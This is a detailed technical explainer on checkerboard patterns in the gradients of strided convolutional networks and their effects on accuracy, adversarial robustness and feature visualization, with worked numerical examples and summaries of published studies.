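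Their main result compares the accuracy of four classifiers trained with and without the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested two versions of the filtered layer, one that adds its bias before the filter and one that adds it after. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Network | No filter | With filter (two versions) |
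|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.585 | 0.645 and 0.671 |
| VGG8 | 0.795 | 0.840 and 0.839 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.812 | 0.862 and 0.862 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.852 | 0.863 and 0.863 |

All four networks improved, ResNet-18 by 5 percentage points and ResNet-101 by about 1. The small classifier gained the most, as one would expect if uneven overlap compounds over its four strided layers. Kinoshita and Kiya conclude that the checkerboard pattern in the gradients had been harming the networks' performance.

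But the filter also smooths the feature map in the forward pass, before the strided layer discards samples. This is anti-aliased downsampling, the same basic idea as Zhang's blurring, and it could improve accuracy on new images even if the pattern in the gradients had no effect on learning. The small classifier has the most to gain under this explanation too, because it discards samples at all four of those layers.

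All four networks without the filter had accuracies of 0.999 or higher on the training images, so the uneven gradients had not prevented them from fitting their training data. The filter helped with unfamiliar images, which hints that it made the networks less sensitive to small shifts, but cleaner gradients might also lead training to a solution that generalizes better.

The experiment's conditions may also have enlarged the gain. Kinoshita and Kiya trained without data augmentation, the common practice of adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. Augmentation also teaches a network to tolerate small shifts, so a filter that does the same could make less difference in a network trained with it. They also report only one accuracy for each version and don't show how much it varies between repeated runs. This omission matters most for ResNet-101, which gained only 1 point.

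Separating the two explanations would require a network that computes the ordinary strided convolution in the forward pass and applies the filter only to the gradient. If its accuracy rose as much as in the table, the improvement would be due to the cleaner gradients. Kinoshita and Kiya's comparison does not include such a network.

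## Does the network really respond more to the pixels the pattern marks?

Researchers often call the checkerboard pattern an artifact, which can mean two things. An artifact can be a wrong measurement, as when a speck of dust on a telescope lens is mistaken for a star. It can also be a correct measurement that is uninformative about the question being studied, such as an accurate temperature reading taken beside an oven when the question is about the weather.

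The pattern is a correct measurement of the network's response. In the seven-pixel example, changing single pixels moved the score exactly as the gradient predicted, and the same is true when all the taps are equal. With the kernel (1, 1, 1), a stride of 2 and seven pixels of value 5, each of the three outputs is 15. Raising x(2) by 1 adds 2 to their sum, while raising x(3) by 1 adds 1. Because the layer is linear, this 2-to-1 ratio holds for changes of any size.

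The difference can remain even when the gradient is zero. With a bias of −16 and a ReLU, the outputs and the gradient are all zero, but raising x(2) by 3 increases the sum to 4, while raising x(3) by 3 increases it only to 2.

In the example with a 16 × 16 image of ones, *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) describes the pattern as noise, but those gradient values are exact too. They are an artifact only in the other sense, because a uniform image has no content that could explain a grid.

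### Positions that a 1 × 1 layer ignores

The most extreme case is the 1 × 1 kernel at stride 2, which sends no gradient to three out of every four input positions. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that this adds noise to images reconstructed by gradient descent. But the zero gradients are correct, because changing the input at the skipped positions cannot alter the layer's output.

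A position skipped by one branch of a residual block can still affect the output through the other branch, as in ResNet-18. In the original ResNet-50, however, both branches begin with a 1 × 1 convolution at stride 2 (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*). The two convolutions start in the same corner and skip the same positions, so three quarters of the values in the feature map they receive have no effect on the classification. The photograph's pixels can still affect it, because earlier layers with larger kernels have already spread each pixel's influence over several positions.

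He and colleagues tested whether the ignored positions held anything useful. They moved the stride from the 1 × 1 convolution to the 3 × 3 convolution after it, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 76.21% to 76.66%. Replacing the network's first convolution with three smaller ones brought it to 76.87%. Finally, they put 2 × 2 average pooling in front of the 1 × 1 convolution on the other branch and removed that convolution's stride, which brought it to 77.16%. The changes also added about 13% more computation, which may explain part of the gain. Still, it seems that the original network was discarding useful information, and the zeros in its gradient were no guide to where that information lay. (PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 already includes the first of these changes, so two gradient images labelled "ResNet-50" may come from different designs.)

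Herdt and colleagues also found signs that networks with similar strides share the same blind spots. They reconstructed photographs from the internal values of a ResNet-50, either by adjusting pixels along the gradient or with an image generator, StyleGAN2. To judge a reconstruction, they fed it and the original photograph to another network and measured how similar the internal values were, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the results for reconstructions of animal photographs from the network's first stage:

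| Judging network | Gradient descent | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, with strided convolutions | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| VGG19, with max pooling | 0.722 | 0.801 |

The order reverses when the evaluating network has no strided convolutions. Herdt and colleagues attribute this to the downsampling the two ResNets share, which would make ResNet-34 less sensitive to errors on the pixels that ResNet-50 responds to less. But the two ResNets are also similar in other ways, so stride may not explain the whole difference.

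### The shift test

Moving the photograph by one pixel and computing the gradient again can separate the architecture's effect from the photograph's. The architecture's effect stays in place on the pixel grid, while the effect of the photograph's content moves with the photograph.

Suppose a layer has the kernel (1, 1, 1), a stride of 2, a bias of −1 and a ReLU, and the score is the sum of its outputs. The image is a bright bar five pixels wide:

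```
pixel            0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
image            0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1  0  0  0  0
gradient         0  0  0  0  1  1  2  1  1  0  0  0  0

shifted image    0  0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1  0  0  0
gradient         0  0  0  0  1  1  2  1  2  1  1  0  0
```

The region with a nonzero gradient follows the bar, and its centre moves from pixel 6 to pixel 7. The twos stay on even pixels. The region also widens from five pixels to seven, because the bar now activates three outputs instead of two. The effects of the content and the grid are therefore not entirely separate, since the layer's response to the content depends on where the content falls on the grid.

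The test can't distinguish between the two explanations if the bar moves by two pixels. The entire gradient moves with the bar, so a pattern that repeats every two pixels lines up with itself.

Averaging over many photographs serves a similar purpose. Their contents rarely line up, so a pattern that came from them would probably fade. Muzellec, Andéol and colleagues averaged gradients inside a ResNet50 over 128 images and still saw a checkerboard (*Gradient strikes back*, 2023, an earlier version of *Saliency Strikes Back*).

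The test can also mislead when the sampling grid itself depends on the image. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) describes a downsampling method by Chaman and Dokmanić that chooses which phase to keep by comparing the energy of the candidates. When the photograph moves by one pixel, the chosen samples move with it. A checkerboard pattern in such a network would therefore move with the photograph, even though the stride produced it. Max pooling has the same problem in a milder form, because the position of the maximum depends on the content.

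### A texture with the same period as the stride

The hardest case is a photograph that contains a real texture with the same period as the stride, such as stripes one pixel wide in a network with a stride of 2. Take the kernel (1, −1) at stride 2, followed by a ReLU and a sum. For the stripes 1, 0, 1, 0, every output is 1 and the gradient is 1, −1, 1, −1. Shifting the image by one pixel gives 0, 1, 0, 1. The convolution now outputs −1 everywhere, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the gradient is also zero and the pattern disappears instead of staying in place or moving with the image.

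A second channel with the kernel (−1, 1) responds to the shifted stripes. Adding it changes the gradient to −1, 1, −1, 1, which does follow the image. Together, the two channels detect the stripes in either position. In this case, the fine pattern in the gradient is a response to the stripes in the image, and blurring the gradient would erase that pattern.

Trained networks can use extra channels in a similar way. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* found in one experiment that redundancy among the intermediate channels was important for telling oscillating inputs apart. But it also found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could in principle have learned filters that did. A network may therefore fail to distinguish a fine texture from a change in brightness.

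The pattern's location also helps identify its cause. A response to stripes should appear only in the striped parts of a photograph, such as a shirt or a window blind, while a pattern caused by the stride can also appear in plain sky.

### How much the sampling grid affects predictions

If the grid's position matters to the network, its predictions should change when the photograph shifts relative to the grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) cites Azulay and Weiss, and Zhang, for this effect in convolutional networks.

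Ercan's own experiments concern vision transformers, which divide the image into square patches, so every pixel has the same overlap count. But an edge in the photograph may fall inside a patch or between two patches. Ercan ran each trained network four times, first with the patch grid in its usual place and then with the grid shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically or both ways. Ercan then realigned the four outputs with the photograph and averaged them. The networks were built on two pretrained transformers, DINOv2 and DINOv3, and needed no retraining.

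| Task | Usual grid | Average of four grids |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel (ADE20K), DINOv2 | 43.77 | 45.16 |
| Labelling every pixel (ADE20K), DINOv3 | 48.82 | 49.58 |
| Matching points between images, DINOv2 | 24.43 | 28.18 |
| Matching points between images, DINOv3 | 39.02 | 39.98 |
| Estimating depth, DINOv3 (error, lower is better) | 0.6506 | 0.6277 |

The labelling scores measure, out of 100, how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones. The matching scores are percentages of correct matches. All five results improved, mostly by a small amount. On street scenes, the DINOv2 network's labelling score rose by 1.44 points overall and by 1.97 points within five pixels of a boundary between objects. One would expect the grid to matter most near these boundaries, because a patch there can contain parts of two objects.

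Averaging four predictions often helps for reasons unrelated to a grid, so Ercan also compared different ways of choosing the four runs. On street scenes, a single run scored 52.90. Averaging four runs gave 53.00 with random shifts smaller than a patch, 53.22 with generic whole-pixel shifts, and 53.53 with the four regular grid positions. But shifts smaller than a patch also change how the photograph lies on the grid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grid's effect. Shifts by whole patches would be a better control, since they leave the division into patches unchanged away from the borders.

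These are differences in accuracy, so they don't measure how often a prediction changes when the grid moves. They also concern the grid as a whole, so they don't show whether the pixels a checkerboard marks have more influence in a trained network.

### Predicting output changes from a filtered gradient

Muzellec and colleagues studied this question by using the gradient to predict how the network's output changes with the image. A small change ε to an image x should change the output by about ε·∇f(x). As they removed more of the fine variation from the gradient, the prediction became only slightly worse, even with a cut-off frequency of 10 instead of the full 224. They concluded that the fine variation is mostly noise.

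If ε is smooth, so that neighbouring pixels change by the same amount, the fine variation in the gradient cancels out and the test can't detect it. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, *Gradient strikes back* used 100 random directions drawn uniformly from a sphere. These changes look like television static and on average contain all frequencies at equal strength, so they could in principle reveal a role for fine detail.

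But they reveal it only weakly. Take a gradient that alternates between 2 and 1, and a filtered version that is 1.5 everywhere. The two make different predictions for three kinds of change to a pair of neighbouring pixels:

| Change to the pair | True change in output | Filtered prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the even pixel rises by 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Even rises by 1, odd falls by 1 | 1 | 0 |

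If the two pixels vary independently, each with variance 1, the output has variance 2² + 1² = 5, and the error of the filtered prediction has variance 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The filtered gradient therefore accounts for 90% of the output's variance, even though it has lost the pattern completely and one pixel really has twice the influence of the other.

High dimensions weaken the test further. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The predicted effect of a step in that direction is typically about 1/388 of the effect of an equal step along the gradient. Curvature in the network's response can easily exceed such a small effect, and then every version of the gradient would predict about equally badly.

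*Saliency Strikes Back* reports controls that partly address this concern. On two newer classifiers, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, replacing the gradient with zeros or shuffling its values gave errors about ten times as large as those of the most heavily filtered gradient, so the coarse part of the gradient does help to predict the output. But with random directions like those above, filtering adds squared error in proportion to the power of the variation it removes. If the controls used such directions, a tenfold difference in error would mean that filtering removed at most about 1% of the gradient's power. The test measures how strong the fine variation is and can't establish that this variation is false.

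A sharper test would add a checkerboard to the image, raising some pixels and lowering their neighbours by the same amount. A gradient filtered to remove the pattern predicts no change in the output. If the output changes as the unfiltered gradient predicts, the pattern correctly shows how the network responds to changes of that size.

### Uneven gradients and adversarial attacks

Adversarial attacks come close to such a test because they make small, chosen changes to an image to cause a misclassification. The simplest attack computes the gradient of the classification error and changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the error. It uses the fine detail in the gradient as well as the coarse part. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that the average size of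 this gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was to attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range. Gradients can therefore predict the effect of perturbations that a person would dismiss as noise, although this result doesn't isolate the checkerboard's contribution.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* suggests that the pattern could make adversarial attacks worse. If a few pixels have much more influence than the rest, small changes to those pixels may have unusually large effects. Odena and colleagues say they did not investigate this.

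Whether uneven gradients help an attacker depends on what the attacker may change. Compare the gradient 2, 1, 2, 1 with a flat one of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5:

| Limit on the attack | Largest change, uneven gradient | Largest change, flat gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel changes by at most 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Squared changes sum to at most 1 | 3.16 | 3 |
| Only one pixel changes, by at most 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

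The unevenness helps an attacker most when they can change only a few pixels. It makes no difference under the most common limit, which allows a small change to every pixel.

This comparison holds the sum of the gradient fixed, but a stride could also change the gradient's overall size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in an untrained network without residual connections, the sum of the squared gradient values is the same on average whether or not the strides treat all pixels equally. If that sum is fixed, an attack that may change every pixel a little has less effect when the gradient is uneven. For example, spreading the gradient evenly over only a quarter of the pixels, instead of all of them, would halve the largest possible effect. So the theory doesn't support the suggestion for this kind of attack, at least before training.

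Their experiments compared three ways of shrinking feature maps in small classifiers: strides, max pooling and average pooling. They trained 20 networks of each kind on CIFAR-10, and all had similar accuracy on unaltered images. The networks with average pooling resisted attacks best. That fits Odena and colleagues' suggestion, but average pooling also makes the whole gradient smaller. According to the theory, each 2 × 2 average halves the gradient's size in an untrained network. The advantage may therefore have nothing to do with how evenly the gradient is spread across the pixels.

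Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba give a clearer example of how a stride can help an attacker. Their toy system measures horizontal changes in brightness and keeps only the values at even rows and columns. An attacker who knows this can alter the pixels that the sampling keeps and use the discarded ones to hide the alteration. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the system's output is completely different.

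They then modified full classifiers to reduce aliasing. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the weakest version of a strong multi-step attack rose from 11.73% to 61.67%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.63% to 87.44%. Against an attack four times as strong, the modified network was only 5.65% accurate, compared with 42.08% for an unmodified network trained on adversarial examples. The modifications also changed the ReLUs, and blurring without one of those changes worked much less well in the ResNet-50, so the improvement can't be credited to downsampling alone.

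Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling*, changed only the downsampling. Their layer computes the frequencies in a feature map and discards those the smaller map can't represent. Its backward pass restores the original size without adding higher frequencies, so a constant upstream gradient stays flat. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a weak multi-step attack rose only from 7.15% to 10.00%. Grabinski and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, found that cutting off the frequencies abruptly also causes distortions. They report that a modified version better resists both attacks and common image defects.

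The layer helped far more when Grabinski and colleagues also trained the network on simple adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, accuracy rose from 0.00% to 36.69%. With the same training, Zhang's blur reached only 0.06%, even though it contains the box filter and so also keeps a constant upstream gradient flat. The large difference in accuracy between two layers that both avoid the checkerboard pattern in this sense suggests that the even gradient was not what made the network robust.

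## The pattern in feature visualizations, and what jitter and blurring do to it

In a feature visualization, the gradient's unevenness accumulates over hundreds or thousands of steps. For a layer with the kernel (1, 1, 1), a stride of 2 and a score that sums the outputs, the gradient is the same repeating 2, 1, 2, 1 at every step. If the image starts as uniform grey and each step adds a tenth of the gradient, neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1 after one step and by 10 after a hundred.

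In a trained network, much of the gradient changes from step to step because the image changes. Contributions with random signs add up only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, a component that stays on the same pixels is 100 times as large as in a single gradient, but a randomly varying one is only about 10 times as large. The grid can therefore stand out more in a feature visualization than in any single gradient.

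The score can also feed the pattern. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released code that starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever a chosen layer responds to. It does so by raising the sum of the layer's squared outputs, so the upstream gradient is proportional to the outputs themselves. If the small layer above maximizes half that sum, starting from an image of ones, the first steps are:

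| Steps | Even pixels | Odd pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.85 | 2.43 | 1.43 |

Each step raises the outputs, which makes the next gradient larger. DeepDream prevents this by rescaling every gradient to a standard size, but the difference between neighbouring pixels still grows by the same amount at each step.

### Moving the image between steps

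Jitter is the simplest countermeasure. At each step, the program moves the image by a random offset, computes the gradient, and moves the result back. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* shows two DeepDream images. The one made with the network at a fixed position has severe artifacts, while the one made with a new position at each step has much milder ones. The comparison is by eye, but the algebra predicts the result.

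Take a linear network, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels with weights w(i). The weights are also the gradient. If the image moves d pixels to the right, pixel i lands on position i + d and its gradient becomes w(i + d). Averaging over the offsets 0 to P − 1 gives

(w(i) + w(i + 1) + … + w(i + P − 1))/P,

which is a box filter of width P applied to the gradient. If the weights repeat every P pixels, this sum contains each value of the cycle exactly once, so every pixel gets the same average.

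The range of offsets has to match the period. Two layers with the kernel (1, 1, 1) and a stride of 2 gave the gradient 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four pixels. Jitter changes it as follows:

| Offsets | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2.5, 2.5, 2, 2 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2.67, 2, 2.33, 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 |

Two offsets remove the fine pattern and leave the coarse one. To remove every pattern, the offsets must cover a full period, whose length is the product of all the strides between the image and the target unit. For the last layers of a standard ResNet that product is 32, which requires 32 horizontal and 32 vertical offsets, or 1,024 combinations. The original notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, draws each offset from −32 to 32, and its default target is a GoogLeNet layer with a total stride of 16. The 65 possible offsets cover that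 period four times with one left over, so the coverage is almost even.

But the program draws one random offset per step and may take only a few steps. For a two-pixel pattern in one direction, each step is about equally likely to favour the even or the odd pixels, so the imbalance grows with the square root of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it. About 32% of the pattern typically remains after 10 steps, and about 2% after 2,560. Jitter also has less effect on the irregular noise that Odena and colleagues attribute to max pooling.

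### What ReLUs change

In a linear network, jitter over 32 pixels would be a drastic remedy, because a 32-pixel box filter destroys nearly all detail. It does less damage in a real network, where the ReLUs let the gradient follow the content of the image. The bright bar from the shift test shows how. Its gradient had twos on the even pixels both before and after the bar moved by one pixel. Moving the second gradient back and averaging gives

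```
pixel                    0  1  2  3    4  5    6    7    8  9    10
bar                      0  0  0  0    1  1    1    1    1  0    0
gradient, original       0  0  0  0    1  1    2    1    1  0    0
gradient, moved back     0  0  0  1    1  2    1    2    1  1    0
average                  0  0  0  0.5  1  1.5  1.5  1.5  1  0.5  0
```

The grid has disappeared, and the average is a symmetrical hump over the bar.

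Jitter can even preserve the finest stripes. For the striped image 1, 0, 1, 0 from the previous section, with the kernel (1, −1) alone or together with (−1, 1), the results are:

| Layer | Original gradient | Moved by one pixel and back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no ReLU | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| One channel with ReLU | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Two channels with ReLU | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

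Jitter fully preserves the two-channel gradient, which a blur would erase. Jitter therefore has an advantage over blurring, because it can distinguish a texture that the network detects everywhere from a pattern tied to one alignment with the grid.

The middle row also shows that cancellation is incomplete when a ReLU is inactive in some positions. Jitter changes the optimization target to the average score over all offsets. An image that excites a unit only in one exact position therefore scores lower than one that excites it in many, even if the response in that one position is real.

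### Four ways to hold back fine variation

Other remedies act on fine variation directly, whether or not it follows the grid. Some change the optimum, the image the procedure would eventually settle on, while others change only the path towards it.

**Blurring the image.** After each gradient step, the program blurs the whole image. Suppose the blur multiplies some spatial frequency by b, the step size is η, and the gradient at that frequency stays at g. One round turns the component x into b(x + ηg), which stops changing when

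x = ηg · b/(1 − b).

For the blur (1, 2, 1)/4, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels has b = 0.96 and settles at about 25ηg. A four-pixel wave settles at ηg, and the finest stripe settles at zero. Subtracting a penalty ½λx² from the score, with λ = (1 − b)/(ηb), would give the same resting points, so blurring changes the optimum. *Feature Visualization* accordingly describes blurring as a penalty on each frequency.

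In Øygard's blog post *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), the blur narrows as the optimization proceeds, so coarse shapes form before detail. (Olah and colleagues credit Øygard with blurring the gradient, but the post describes blurring between steps as a smoothness prior, which is consistent with blurring the image.) Tyka's *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016) replaces the blur with a filter that smooths noise but preserves edges. Such a filter averages pixels mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, so it should work best on a faint checkerboard and could preserve a strong one as if it were made of edges.

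A **total variation penalty** discourages differences between neighbouring pixels by subtracting λ times the sum of |x(i + 1) − x(i)| from the score. This lowers the gradient by 2λ at a pixel brighter than both its neighbours and raises it by 2λ at a pixel darker than both, so the gradient 2, 1 becomes 2 − 2λ, 1 + 2λ. At λ = 0.25 both values are 1.5 and the stripe stops growing.

In one dimension, the total variation penalty is λh for a single edge of height h, and about 100 times as much for stripes of the same height that alternate every pixel across 100 pixels. The penalty is no larger for a sharp edge than for a gradual one of the same height, so total variation tends to soften edges less than blurring does. It still lowers their contrast, and it also changes the optimum.

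**Blurring the gradient.** Here the program blurs each gradient before adding it and leaves the accumulated image alone. At an optimum the gradient is zero, and a blurred zero is still zero, so the optimum stays where it was. Fine detail just takes longer to form. Suppose the score is highest when a fine component equals 1 and falls off as −½(x − 1)², the blur multiplies that component by 0.05, and the step size is 0.5. The two kinds of blurring then give

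| Steps | Component after blurring the image | Component after blurring the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.026 | 0.994 |

Gradient blurring is not a penalty, although it looks like one when optimization stops after 10 steps. The exception is a blur that removes some frequency completely, as (1, 2, 1)/4 does with the finest stripe, because that component then never changes from its starting value.

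**Optimizing scaled Fourier coefficients.** A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. The program therefore optimizes coefficients z and multiplies each by w = 1/f before building the image, so that coefficients of equal size give a photograph's typical balance of coarse and fine detail. The gradient for z contains a factor of w, and converting the change in z back into an image multiplies by w again, so plain gradient ascent changes each wave in proportion to w². In an image 224 pixels wide, the coarsest wave has 112 times the w of the finest and changes about 12,500 times as fast for the same gradient.

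This is gradient filtering in different coordinates. Any image remains possible, so the optimum does not change.

The scaling is essential. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) credits the Fourier representation itself with suppressing fine artifacts, but its equation contains no scaling by frequency. Without scaling, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent follows exactly the same path as it does on pixels. (An adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size of each coefficient, could still follow a different one.)

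Mordvintsev's notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, in a copy posted by izgzhen (2018), uses an earlier relative of this method. It splits the gradient into five bands from coarse to fine, scales each to the same strength and adds them back together. According to the notebook, blurring the image would also strengthen coarse structure relative to fine detail, but would take more steps. With the bands equalized, 10 steps at each of three image sizes gave a smooth picture. The splitting uses transposed convolutions at stride 2. Their kernel, (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), has equal phase sums, so they add no checkerboard to a constant signal.

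When a score has a single peak, the path to it doesn't affect the result. But a neural network's score has many local peaks, and holding back fine variation early can lead the optimization to a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their Fourier method mainly saves time or also selects better peaks. Images from ordinary ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that ordinary ascent is merely slow. But the Fourier method still seemed to reduce the fine patterns when all other remedies were switched off.

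### The 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* combines the Fourier method with random transformations. Most of its images come from 2,560 steps of the optimizer Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. The coefficients also separate the typical correlations between red, green and blue. At each step, the program

1. pads the image by 16 pixels;
2. jitters it by up to 16 pixels;
3. scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
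4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5;
5. jitters it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. crops off the padding.

Scaling and rotation move different parts of the image by different amounts. At 100 pixels from the centre, a 5% enlargement moves a point by 5 pixels and a 5-degree rotation by about 9. The image can therefore line up with the sampling grid in many more ways than with jitter alone.

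Olah and colleagues found that the combination looked better than the Fourier method alone, and that the Fourier images developed faster than those optimized as pixels. They note that fair comparisons are difficult because each method needs its own settings.

### What strided layers leave unexplained

Olah and colleagues consider strided convolution and pooling an important but incomplete explanation of the fine patterns. They add that the patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples.

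Later evidence supports their caution. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied the 2017 Fourier method to all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer and averaged the spectra of the images. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG. VGG has five pooling layers, while a standard vision transformer downsamples only once, when it cuts the image into patches, so the amount of downsampling evidently doesn't predict the amount of high-frequency noise by itself.

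Training also affects the patterns. According to Fel and colleagues, they appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. Such training need not change the strides.

*Peeking inside Convnets* suggests another possible contributor to the pattern. Each layer discards details such as pose and lighting, so running the network backwards requires guessing them. If the guesses in different layers are inconsistent, the errors could build up with depth. The post offers this as a hypothesis, after finding that its method produced clear images for a network with five convolutional layers but much stranger ones for deeper networks.

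### What the remedies take out or put in

Blurring and total variation penalties weaken edges, whiskers and the weave of fabric as well as checkerboards. Both *Feature Visualization* and Fel and colleagues warn that these methods suppress real high-frequency features along with the noise. If a unit detects fine texture, a smooth visualization can therefore misrepresent that texture.

Random transformations also lower the score that the visualization is meant to maximize. Fel and colleagues ran the 2017 Fourier method on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, with and without them. The class score reached 12.4 without the transformations and only 3.22 with them, although the images made with them looked more like photographs.

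A learned image prior restricts the optimization to pictures that a separate generator can produce, or rewards pictures to which a model of real images assigns high probability. This gives the most photorealistic results of any method, but a viewer can't tell which parts come from the network under study. If a generator trained on photographs adds whiskers to a dog, the classifier may have responded only to the muzzle.

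Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, tries to avoid learned priors. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests lie). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases. People recognize objects mainly from the phases, so the image can still become recognizable. MACO runs for 256 steps and needs only two random changes at each step, a little noise and a crop that covers a quarter of the image on average.

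A checkerboard across the whole image can't grow under this constraint, because its waves can never be stronger than in an average photograph. They can still line up to concentrate their energy in one place. Like a penalty, the constraint changes the optimum, but no gradient, however strong, can overcome it.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method on 500 ImageNet classes. The table gives the FID (lower is better) and the percentage of images that a separate classifier, VGG16, assigned to the intended class.

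| Network visualized | FID, 2017 method | FID, MACO | VGG16, 2017 method | VGG16, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 250 | 231 | 30% | 64% |
| ViT | 258 | 242 | 30% | 50% |
| ResNetV2 | 318 | 313 | 20% | 90% |

The FID rewards similarity to photographs, so it favours MACO, which takes its magnitudes from them. The results from VGG16 are stronger evidence for MACO, and five other classifiers also recognized its images more often. But tests on other networks don't reward an image for showing a quirk specific to the original network, which might be what a researcher is looking for.

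A study with 174 participants comes closer to testing whether the images explain anything. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square hidden, and chose the one they thought would excite a unit more. Those who had first seen MACO images of the unit did significantly better than those who had seen images from the 2017 method. The group that saw the 2017 images did not differ significantly from people who saw no visualization.

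Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. A visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature, and MACO does not allow that departure.

### Whether a clean visualization shows how the network works

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. The researchers added a small circuit to Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images made by optimization. The circuit left each output unit's behavior on photographs unchanged, but for synthetic images it substituted a different unit or even a fixed picture such as the Mona Lisa. The visualizations became completely misleading, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The classifier inside the circuit was right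 99.49% of the time, so even visualizations made with the 2017 method remain easy to distinguish from photographs.

Few people would build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the original network. They compared the internal values produced by photographs of a class with those produced by a visualization of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

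The result shows that the 2017 remedies, which make an image look much more natural to a person, don't make the network process it like a photograph. It doesn't show that leftover checkerboards are the cause, because the visualizations also differ from photographs in colour, composition and the strength of the responses they produce. Repeating the test with and without jitter would help to separate the causes.

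Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which images have the highest and lowest activation, and the values at those images, cannot guarantee useful predictions for other images unless one already knows a lot about the network. Their proof applies even to a perfect optimizer, so better noise removal cannot remove this limit. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and testing these by other means.

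### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still relies heavily on the older remedies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that plain optimization often produces high-frequency artifacts, and uses rotation, scaling and cropping similar to the 2017 recipe. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) represents the image as a sum of components at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and optimizes them all at once. Many of these components can represent slow variation, but very few can represent the finest stripes, so coarse structure develops faster. Any image remains possible, as with scaled Fourier coefficients, because the finest component alone can produce it. At each step the program also adds noise and shifts the image by up to 56 pixels in either direction. The target networks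 are versions of CLIP, which matches images to text. They divide their input into 32-pixel patches, so the shifts cover the whole period of the patch grid.

The resulting images had roughly the same spectrum as photographs. In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, optimizing pixels directly produced noise, and random changes with several networks produced some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the multiple resolutions produced recognizable scenes, though they report that the resolutions weren't sufficient without the random changes either. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the method with a smallest component of 8 × 8.

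*VITAL* (2025) matches the distribution of activations inside the network to the one that real images produce, rather than targeting frequencies. The network under study and CLIP both classified its images more accurately than MACO's, and its images were easier to interpret in two user studies. But because real images guide the result, it is again harder to know which details the unit itself requires.

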